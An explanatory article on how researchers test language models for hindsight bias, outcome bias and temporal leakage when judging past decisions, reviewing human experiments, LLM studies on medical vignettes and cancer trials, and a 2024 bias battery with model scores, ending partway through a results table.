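# Testing language models for hindsight bias and temporal leakage in judging past decisions

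## What a fair judgment of a past decision requires

A fair judgment of a past decision uses only what the decision maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how difficult people find this, and the same question arises for large language models. Someone who asks a model whether a doctor was right to operate, or whether a bank should have made a loan, often knows the outcome and may mention it. Even if they don't, the model may have been trained on text that reveals it. Researchers therefore run two kinds of test. In one, they state an outcome in the question and measure how much it changes the model's rating of the decision. In the other, they ask the model to reason as of a past date and measure how much its answer draws on information from after that date.

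A judgment of a past decision can go wrong in several ways. Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. Outcome bias is rating the quality of a decision by its outcome when the outcome gives no new information about the choice. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after a given date influences a judgment that should use only information from before that date.

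Suppose a surgeon operated in 2015, when the best available figures put the risk of death at 8%, and the patient died. Three colleagues review the case in 2020. The first thinks anybody could have seen the death coming and puts the risk at 30%, which is hindsight bias. The second accepts the 8% and agrees that the operation was worth it at those odds, but marks the surgeon down because the patient died, which is outcome bias. The third relies on a 2018 trial that found the operation more dangerous than doctors had believed. This is temporal leakage, and it would be a mistake even if the patient had lived.

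The terms overlap because a decision's outcome is information from after the decision date. Leakage is broader, since it covers anything learned after that date. It can make a judgment unfair, and it can also make the judgment look impressively accurate.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight bias* (2012) describes the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event, and reports more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject. The founding experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with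 or without a peace settlement. The other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases.

Each student was randomly assigned to one of five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, so three of these groups were given a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage.

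English-speaking students who read no ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21.3% without the ending and 38.4% with it. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, and the estimate rose for all 24 reported endings, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

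A rise of this kind is not in itself an error, because an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff conceded that a judge who had already seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, could properly raise his estimate on hearing of another Gurkha victory. His second experiment ruled out this justification by asking eighty students, who read passages with endings, to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The correct answers were the estimates of people who really did not know. The students overshot these by 9.2 points, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points.

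Fischhoff concluded that judges are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome affects their judgments. His data support this a little less strongly, as he acknowledges, because a student who noticed the outcome's influence but could not undo it would have produced the same numbers. Later work also suggests that people have more control than his students showed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judging with hindsight first rated the actual outcome 58.85% likely on average. When the experimenters then asked them to judge from foresight, the average fell to 49.22%, a correction about as large as the usual bias.

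FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgments with and without hindsight; a small effect of 0.12 appeared only when they pooled all their comparisons. The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), also looked at symptoms of depression and reported its null result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may not be independent. Fischhoff's short passages may be a weaker test of the bias than their fame suggests, but the evidence for the bias does not depend on them, since researchers have found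 it in many other settings, from medical diagnosis to patent evaluation. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, which matters for anyone who hopes to fix it with an instruction, though helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it.

### Baron and Hershey's operation

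Fischhoff asked his students to estimate probabilities, not to judge whether the governor-general had been wise to go to war. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) did ask their subjects to judge decisions, and they told them the odds to keep hindsight bias out of those judgments.

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. In two more versions the patient makes the decision himself. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated these and other medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite inexcusable) down to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).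 They were reminded to evaluate the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Across all seven matched pairs, the successful version averaged 0.70 higher.

The students rated both versions of each case, though well apart, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. This probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online and showed each person only one version. The gaps were larger, although the two designs are so different that the comparison is rough.

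| Study | Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Neither study had a group that read the case without an ending, so the gap could come from success raising the rating, death lowering it, or both.

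The students may have credited or blamed the physician for knowing something that the text left out, so Baron and Hershey also asked about gambles. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. The students learned that he had no more relevant information than they did. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

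In the first experiment, in Pennsylvania, the experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, but their ratings still showed the bias. In the online sample, only 44 people said that one should probably or definitely ignore the outcome, and even their ratings differed by 0.75 points between success and failure. The average answer leaned well towards taking the outcome into account. Most of these raters therefore seem to have rated successes and failures differently more on principle than by mistake. To call the difference a bias, one has to show that the principle is wrong for this case.

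### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

Using the outcome to judge a decision is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had, information that only the judge has, and information they share. Only the judge knows the outcome, so it cannot have guided the choice, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew. If all we know is that a space shuttle had an accident, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly.

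A small calculation shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose that a surgeon knows an operation's death rate and the judge does not. As far as the judge can tell, the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The patient dies. Bayes' rule weighs each possible rate by how probable it made the death:

P(8%, given a death) = (0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8

One death has raised the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The judge now has reason to think that the surgeon knowingly took the larger risk, and may rate the decision lower without any bias. Survival would have lowered the probability only to about 0.48 (0.46 / 0.95), because survival is likely under both rates.

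Now suppose the case description states in advance that the death rate is 8%. The rate is then certain both before and after the patient dies, so the death adds no information about the risk the surgeon took. If the rating falls after the death, that is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey printed the figure in their bypass case for this reason.

In an intermediate case, the surgeon was as uncertain as the judge about the rate. The death still raises the probability of the 8% rate to 0.8, and the hospital should take that into account before the next operation. But when the surgeon made his decision, the two rates were equally likely given what he knew, so the average risk was 5%. A judge who uses the 0.8 to fault that decision is relying on evidence the surgeon did not have.

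Baron and Hershey tested a similar point in their last experiment. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was ordinary, with half its cards red, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown mixture. In one condition, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it, so switching is a worse decision after a win than after a loss. The students reacted in the opposite way. After two wins, 13 of 29 became more willing to let this classmate decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

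In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a methodological study of how to evaluate decisions by people and language models, Helzner (2026) writes that outcomes can directly measure decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities. The same condition applies to tests of language models. A change in the model's rating counts as outcome bias only if the question includes everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Otherwise, the model may be correctly inferring something the question left out.

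### Outcomes in the prompt and outcomes in the weights

In all these experiments, the experimenters stated the outcome in a sentence that they could delete. A tester can do the same with a language model by putting the outcome in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The tester presents the case once with a good outcome, once with a bad one and once with none, then compares the model's ratings. A model normally starts each session without any record of the last, so the tester can give every version to the same model and avoid the problem Baron and Hershey had with students who remembered their earlier answers.

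An outcome in the weights is one that the model learned during training. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that all of the model's answers depend on. A tester cannot delete the result of the Gurkha war from them as one would delete a sentence from a text, so there is no comparison group that doesn't know the outcome. Fischhoff could measure hindsight bias because he chose events obscure enough that his students did not know how they ended. For a model trained on much of the public web, the training data probably included the war, and quite possibly Fischhoff's experiment as well.

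Testers have to rely on substitutes. They can ask about events that happened after the training data end, of which the model is truly ignorant. But these are different events, so a difference in the answers may only mean that one set was harder. Testers can also tell the model to use only what was known before a given date, but this requires it to simulate ignorance, which Fischhoff's second group did badly. Or they can change the names and dates, but the model may still recognise the case, or the changes may remove facts that the decision maker had. Reading the reasoning trace, the text in which a model sets out its reasoning before it answers, helps somewhat. If the trace mentions a later event, that is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of any mention proves little, because the knowledge may have shifted the estimate without appearing in the text.

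Deleting the ending may not be enough, since people who know how an event ended describe its beginnings differently. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the same Wikipedia articles from before and after the events concerned. According to von der Beck's summary in *I knew it all along* (2018), some later versions, those of articles on disasters, selected and presented information in a way that made the event look foreseeable and more likely, while the earlier versions did not. Wikipedia's rules ask for verifiable sources and a neutral tone, but von der Beck points out that an author can follow both and still gather sources one-sidedly, choosing those that lead up to what happened. Fischhoff saw the same pattern in the relevance ratings, and in a written account it means that the choice of facts hints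 at the ending even if no sentence states it.

Readers can pick up hindsight bias from an article. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people from six countries, and another 144 from two, read either a foresight or a hindsight version of an article on the Fukushima nuclear plant. They then estimated how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the 2011 disaster had been, and the hindsight version could increase their bias. Meuer (2022) also treats hindsight bias in written work as a real effect, and looks for its causes in 40 Wikipedia articles and in experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited their own articles.

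Language models learn from text like Wikipedia, so they plausibly absorb some of this slant along with the facts. This is an inference, because the readers in these studies were human. The distortion appeared in articles on disasters but not in articles generally. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2020) also found the encyclopedia less prone to the bias than individuals are, so it is not an especially bad case.

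### Cutoffs, backtests and the Brier score

A tester needs a cutoff date to know which outcomes a model could have learned in training. Developers often publish a stated cutoff, after which they say the model has no training data. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model shows no knowledge of events, and testers have to estimate it from the model's answers. The effective cutoff can be earlier than the stated one because people go on writing about an event for years, so a model whose data end in December may have seen very little about November. It can also be later, because a developer may train the model further on newer material after the main run, and a web page with an old date can contain text added later. A cautious tester assumes the model is ignorant only of events after the later of the two dates.

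Leakage is easier to measure in forecasts than in ratings, because a forecast can be checked against whether the event happened. In a backtest, also known as retrodiction, a model forecasts events that have already been resolved, as if they were still in the future. Testers can score these forecasts immediately instead of waiting for the events to happen, but the model may have already learned the outcomes.

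The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that a model gives each of 100 patients an 8% chance of dying in an operation, and that eight of them die. Each death scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464 and each survival (0.08 − 0)² = 0.0064, so the average is

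(8 × 0.8464 + 92 × 0.0064) / 100 = 0.0736

A forecaster who gives every patient the same probability gets the best average score by stating the true risk. Yet even that forecast scores terribly on a single patient who dies. A Brier score from a handful of questions therefore has the same weakness as a verdict on a surgeon from one operation, and the remedy is to average over many questions.

Averaging scores does not correct for leakage. Suppose the training text included the eight death notices, and the model now gives those eight patients a 90% chance of dying and everyone else 8% as before. Each death then scores 0.01, and the average drops to about 0.0067, which is about eleven times better. The model has become no better at judging surgical risk, but no one can tell from the score alone whether it predicted the deaths or recalled them.

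## The same medical decision rated after a good and a bad outcome

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, asked language models to judge a medical treatment after a good and a bad outcome, much as Baron and Hershey had asked their students. This was one of ten cases, or vignettes, each testing for a different bias known from research on human judgment. Each vignette had two short versions with the same clinical facts, differing only in the feature meant to trigger the bias.

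*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro by having them answer as simulated clinicians. The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question, specified each clinician's specialty, length of experience, gender and place of practice. There were 500 simulated clinicians, and each answered both versions of all ten cases in free text.

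In one case, GPT-4 judged a treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in 0% when the patient did well. Wang and Redelmeier classify this as hindsight bias, but "outcome bias" is more exact because GPT-4 was judging the treatment, not estimating how predictable the result had been.

GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases. It recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. That gap of 63 percentage points compares with 34 for physicians in earlier research. The exception was a case about a screening test, where the model had to combine the test result with how common the disease was. People do this badly, but GPT-4 was right in 94% and 93% of answers to the case's two versions.

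The bias may have disappeared on the screening question because that question has a correct answer the model can calculate. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* reports a result consistent with this explanation. It tested six models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, rewritten to include common clinical biases, and GPT-4 stood out for its resilience. Those questions have an answer key, but there is nothing comparable for whether a treatment was appropriate, so the outcome can influence the model's judgment more.

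Gemini behaved differently from both GPT-4 and human doctors. It showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and it became less likely to order a test when the clinician in a case was under pressure to order one. Petrova gives no Gemini figure for the treatment rated after a good and a bad outcome, so the contrast between 85% and 0% is evidence only about GPT-4.

### How much one vignette can show

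All 500 simulated clinicians' answers came from GPT-4 reading one case, and none of the clinicians' characteristics made a statistically significant difference to the bias. The 85% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if 500 real people had answered independently, but that figure doesn't apply here. The answers show that GPT-4 responds to this case very consistently. They are little evidence of how it would respond to other treatments, because they cover only one treatment case. If Wang and Redelmeier had written nine more treatment cases and found no gap in any of them, the average gap would have been 8.5 points.

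The role-play is a separate problem because a model told to answer as a family doctor may imitate one, including the outcome bias that doctors are known for. The experiment would then measure GPT-4's prediction of how clinicians would rate the decision, which might differ from the rating it would give without the role.

As in the human studies of the bypass case, every version gave the outcome. GPT-4 never condemned the treatment after a good result, but it might often have done so if no outcome had been given. In that case, the good result would explain part of the difference between its judgments after good and bad outcomes.

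The most serious objection is that the outcome may have been evidence. Suppose the case leaves out something the clinician knew, and a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the treatment was inappropriate. Suppose also that inappropriate treatments end badly 60% of the time and appropriate ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(inappropriate, given a bad outcome) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

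P(inappropriate, given a good outcome) = (0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

A judge who calls the treatment inappropriate whenever that is more likely than not will do so every time after a bad outcome and never after a good one. Five hundred such judges, all perfectly rational, would produce a gap of 100 percentage points. So a large gap in yes-or-no verdicts doesn't prove any bias unless the case specifies the odds the clinician faced. Giving the same clinical facts in both versions isn't enough, because those facts may still leave the risk uncertain.

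GPT-4 still doesn't look like a fair judge, since a careful reader of the same facts would be unlikely to change the verdict so completely. But the 85-point figure measures how often the model's rating crossed a threshold, so it doesn't show the size of the bias.

### A general warning about bias

One possible remedy is to warn the model about bias. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave a model ten clinical cases with and without one extra sentence: "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning." The model was again GPT-4, according to The Skeptic's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans*.

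With the warning, answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9% and no bias disappeared. The 6.9% figure combines all the biases, so we can't tell from it how the warning affected outcome bias. If the 85-point gap had shrunk by the same proportion, it would still have been about 79 points.

Fischhoff's retrospective reports a similar result for people, with warnings having no discernible effect on hindsight bias. Models pose an added danger because the longer answer looks more careful. A reader who sees a paragraph on the pitfalls of judging by results will naturally assume that the verdict below it has avoided them, but on this evidence the paragraph is a poor indication that it has.

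The warning also did not mention outcomes or ask the model to disregard them, so a more specific instruction might work better. In an editorial on the 2024 study, Zwaan advises clinicians who use a model to try to refute their hypotheses instead of looking for confirmation. They can easily do this for a verdict on a past treatment by asking again in a new session with the outcome reversed or deleted. If the verdict changes and the case already states the odds, the outcome caused the change.

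### The bypass operation, rated by people and by their digital twins

Wang and Redelmeier counted verdicts, whereas Baron and Hershey averaged ratings on a scale, so we can't compare the two gaps directly. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because it used Baron and Hershey's scale, from 3 to −3. As part of a survey of some 500 questions, 2,058 Americans each read one ending of the bypass case and rated the physician's decision. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. When the same people rated the same version again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

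The two versions also differed in the operation's stated death rate, which was 8% when the patient survived and 2% when he died. On the stated odds, the physician whose patient died had made the better decision, yet participants rated him lower. The gap of 0.78 probably understates the outcome's effect on their ratings, since the difference in risk should have pushed them the other way.

Toubia and colleagues then built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model (GPT-4.1-mini in the main analysis) the person's answers to other parts of the survey and telling it to answer new questions as that person would. In the bypass case, the twins all rated the decision from correct to clearly correct, with no significant difference between the success and the death, so they did not reproduce the human gap.

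This is weak evidence that the twins judged fairly, although it looks like the opposite of GPT-4's behaviour. The unequal risks strengthen the human result but make the twins' result ambiguous. If a twin gave the physician extra credit for the lower risk and took off about the same amount for the death, the averages would match even though the outcome had influenced the ratings. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a gap.

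The twins may have rated doctors generously. In another question, a flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5% of the people who take it. About 45% of the human participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Toubia and colleagues ask whether the twins trust the medical profession more than people do. A model that approves of almost any medical decision will show no outcome bias when rating one, even if it can't separate a decision from its result.

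GPT-4 condemned a treatment while playing a clinician, and GPT-4.1-mini approved one while playing an ordinary American. The models, cases and roles all differed, so we can't tell which caused the different results. Testing newer models may not resolve this, because they are not always better at playing a role. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) compared models' imitations of biased choices with the choices people actually made. GPT-4.1 imitated people best, and the GPT-5 family often got the pattern of biases wrong. If a newer model's ratings in a role-play differ less between good and bad outcomes, that may only be because the model is worse at imitating people.

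### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats Wang and Redelmeier's treatment case on a model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are several generations old, so their results are best treated as historical.

The closest recent test concerns hindsight bias in models that are not asked to play a role. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations from a public dataset, each with two possible consequences. In some sessions, the models estimated how likely a consequence was without knowing what had happened. In others, the prompt stated that one of the consequences had occurred and asked the model to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Each consequence was used in turn as the stated one. If the models had hindsight bias, they would have rated the stated consequence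 as more likely than they did without knowing the outcome.

The estimates went down slightly instead. This happened with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's average drop was 1.94 points at low reasoning effort and 3.97 at high. Jhang does not claim to know why, but mentions the wording of the request, noise in the original estimates and the models' possible earlier exposure to these public items as possible reasons. Overcorrecting for the outcome would also produce this result.

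A current model might show no hindsight bias about everyday events and still rate a surgeon's decision lower because the patient died. Jhang's models estimated the probability of small domestic events that involved no decision to praise or blame. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that found shifts consistent with hindsight when models compared clinical timelines.

### Why the ending of a known event cannot simply be swapped

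Jhang could present either consequence as true because no record existed to contradict it. Baron and Hershey also invented their patient, so he could live in one version and die in the other. But a historical decision had only one outcome, and a large model's training data usually includes it.

In 1976, for example, the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The feared pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after reports of a paralysing illness among people who had received the vaccine. To test whether a model can judge this decision fairly, a tester might present it with the outcome stated, withheld and reversed. The withheld and reversed versions don't work as they would with an invented patient, because the model's training data may include what happened.

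A model that learned the outcome in training still knows it when the prompt leaves it out. Suppose such a model rates the decision 0.5 on Baron and Hershey's scale whether or not the prompt states the outcome, but would have rated it 1.5 without knowing the outcome. A tester comparing the ratings from the two prompts would conclude that the outcome made no difference, even though knowing it lowered both ratings by a full point. The comparison measures only the effect of mentioning the outcome, which can be zero even when the effect of knowing it is large.

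Asking the model to play someone who doesn't know the answer does not solve the problem either. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. A number suggested beforehand swayed the human participants' estimates, as happens when people guess. Of the twins, the model's simulations of those participants, 98.8% gave the correct answer, 54, so the suggested number did not sway them. Telling the model to answer as of an earlier date does not reliably help. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to describe Twitter as if today were May 1, 2015. Leading models still mention Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company and its new name, and the stronger ones do so more fluently because they have memorized more.

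Reversing a real outcome in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. A model told that a swine flu pandemic swept the country in the winter of 1976 may correct the tester, treat the question as fiction, or accept the claim but still be influenced by its training data. If its rating hardly changes, it may have rated the decision on what officials knew at the time, or it may just not have accepted the reversed outcome as true.

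Even a model that accepts the reversal has a legitimate reason to change its rating. A real pandemic would have needed a more contagious virus, which would probably have given more alarming signs by the spring, when the government made its decision. The model can therefore reasonably infer that the officials had better grounds for acting. The bypass case prevents this inference by stating the death rate, but the tester has no agreed figure to include for swine flu.

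Using a famous decision can also hide hindsight bias. The training text contains decades of commentary on whether the vaccination programme was wise, nearly all of it by people who knew that the pandemic never came. A model can repeat their verdict without assessing the decision. Its rating might then stay the same whichever outcome the prompt gives, so the model would look unbiased even though its rating reflected the commentators' hindsight.

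The cleanest alternative is a model trained only on text from before the event. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) tries this on news about healthcare companies. If a model is trained on text up to 2025, that text may include the result of a clinical trial described in a 2021 article. The study therefore adds a comparison with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, further trained on 18,604 records from before 2020. But GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters and is far weaker than current models. The study acknowledges that differences in quality and in fit to the subject prevent the comparison from isolating hindsight. For a decision made in 1976, the tester would need a capable model trained only on text written by then.

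No published study seems to have asked language models to rate named decisions in war, epidemics, finance or policy with the outcome given, withheld and reversed. One may exist, since research of this kind is scattered across several fields. *HindsightBench* (2026) is similar in that it audits models for remembered outcomes in decision tasks tied to a date, but it deals with economic decisions.

### Cancer trials with their results reversed

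*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) comes closest to reversing a known outcome. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each of 250 randomised cancer trials published between 2005 and 2023 had met its main goal. In one condition, they read abstracts edited to report the opposite of the real result, with as little else changed as possible. A model that relied on its memory of the trial would have answered according to the real result.

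| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Identifier only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed result with the real identifier | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The figures are the share of correct answers, and in the last two rows the correct answer is the reversed one. The identifier is the DOI, a code that identifies a published article. The models followed the altered text almost every time. Adding the real DOI, which might have prompted them to recall the true result, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude and made no difference for GPT-5.2.

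The models had some knowledge of these trials. Given only the DOI, they were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 58.4% for always answering "positive". Some of this gain may not come from memory, since a DOI can reveal the journal and, as Windisch notes, leading journals slightly favour positive results. The gain is small in any case. Models would have far more knowledge of how a war or a financial crisis turned out, and that knowledge would probably be harder to override.

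The task was also much easier than judging a decision, because Windisch asked what had happened in the trial and the answer was in the abstract. A model can report a reversed result accurately while its opinion of the people involved still depends on the real one. These findings therefore show that current models will report a false result when asked to read it, but leave open whether they would use that result to judge a decision.

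Still, the method could be adapted to test for outcome bias. A tester could describe the decision to start each trial, including the evidence available at the time, and ask a model three times whether the decision was reasonable, once with the real result, once with the reversed result and once with no result. The DOI-only condition would help to choose the cases. If a model can't tell from a trial's name or identifier how it ended, withholding the result leaves the model nearly ignorant of it, and reversing the result contradicts little that the model learned in training. This would work for obscure decisions, which have little reputation for a model to repeat. Famous ones would fail the screening because any capable model can name the outcome from the title alone.

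## Hindsight bias in a battery of thirty cognitive biases

GPT-4's swing from 0% to 85% disapproval came from a single medical case. A test battery lets researchers generate hundreds of cases from one pattern and run them on many models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases this way in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*.

They started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and ranked them by how many publications on management decisions mention each one. They kept the top 30, after dropping a few that duplicated others or had no workable test. Hindsight bias ranked 21st, with 638 publications. Outcome bias is not in the set. The closest test is for self-serving bias, where a task fails in one version and succeeds in the other. The model has to say how far its own qualities explain the result, not whether anyone decided well.

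### From a template to 30,000 tests

Each bias has two templates, a control and a treatment, which are usually identical except for the part meant to trigger the bias. In anchoring, for example, a number mentioned beforehand influences a later decision. In the control for this bias, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company and decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment, the model is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than 87%.

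The researchers wrote the fixed wording and left gaps for the details. GPT-4o filled most of the gaps to suit each scenario, and a random generator supplied numbers such as the 87. GPT-4o also wrote the 200 scenarios, by naming eight manager positions in each of 25 industry groups and giving each manager a decision. In one scenario, a clinical operations manager at a drug company must decide whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials after seeing initial Phase 2 results. The battery has five tests for every combination of scenario and bias, which makes 30 × 200 × 5 = 30,000 tests, or 1,000 per bias.

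The models answered the two versions in separate calls and could reason freely before choosing an option. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. They checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Model usage fees for the whole project were less than $800, which helps explain the appeal of test batteries.

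### What the hindsight test measures

Malberg and colleagues based their hindsight test on a 2009 study by Biais and Weber of hindsight bias and investment performance. The prompt describes a quantity and tells the model, in words, how independent evaluators assessed it. The model must then estimate the evaluators' figure, again from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version also gives the true value, which the evaluators did not know. A shift in the model's answer towards the true value counts as hindsight bias. The task resembles Fischhoff's third experiment, in which students guessed what uninformed students had answered.

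One formula scores all 30 biases:

m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ is the model's answer to the control version and a₂ is its answer to the treatment version. The formula measures these answers from the reference values y₁ and y₂. The factor k is 1 or −1 and corrects for the order of the options. Dividing by the larger of the two distances keeps the score between −1 and 1. The published description of the hindsight test does not specify y₁ and y₂, but the true value is the natural choice for both because a shift towards it counts as bias.

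Suppose the evaluators called a new product's prospects "fairly good", and 80% of customers went on to buy it. Without the 80%, the model says that the evaluators estimated 60%. With it, the model says 70%. Taking k as 1, the score is

m = (|60 − 80| − |70 − 80|) / max(20, 10) = (20 − 10) / 20 = 0.5

A score of 0.5 means the answer moved halfway to the truth, a score of 1 means it moved all the way, and a negative score means it moved further away. Because the score is a proportion, it doesn't show how large the move was. If the true value is 80%, going from 70% to 80% scores 1, while going from 20% to 50% scores only 0.5, although the second move is three times as large.

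Some of this movement may be justified. The evaluators did not know the true value, but if they were any good at their job, their estimates would tend to be near it. Suppose that "fairly good" could mean 60% or 70%, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Suppose also that when the true value is 80%, evaluators are twice as likely to have said 70% as 60%. Then

P(70%, given a true value of 80%) = (0.45 × 2) / (0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 1) = 0.90 / 1.45 ≈ 0.62

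A model that picks the likelier figure would be right to switch from 60% to 70%, but it would still score 0.5 for hindsight bias. Fischhoff could compare his students' guesses with real estimates, but Malberg and colleagues' evaluators are fictional, so there is no correct answer for a model's guess to exceed.

### Scores of twenty models from 2024

The model versions date from January to September 2024. Their developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the hindsight scores next to those for anchoring and for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

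| Model | Hindsight bias | Anchoring | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Yi-Large | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
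| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Small | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
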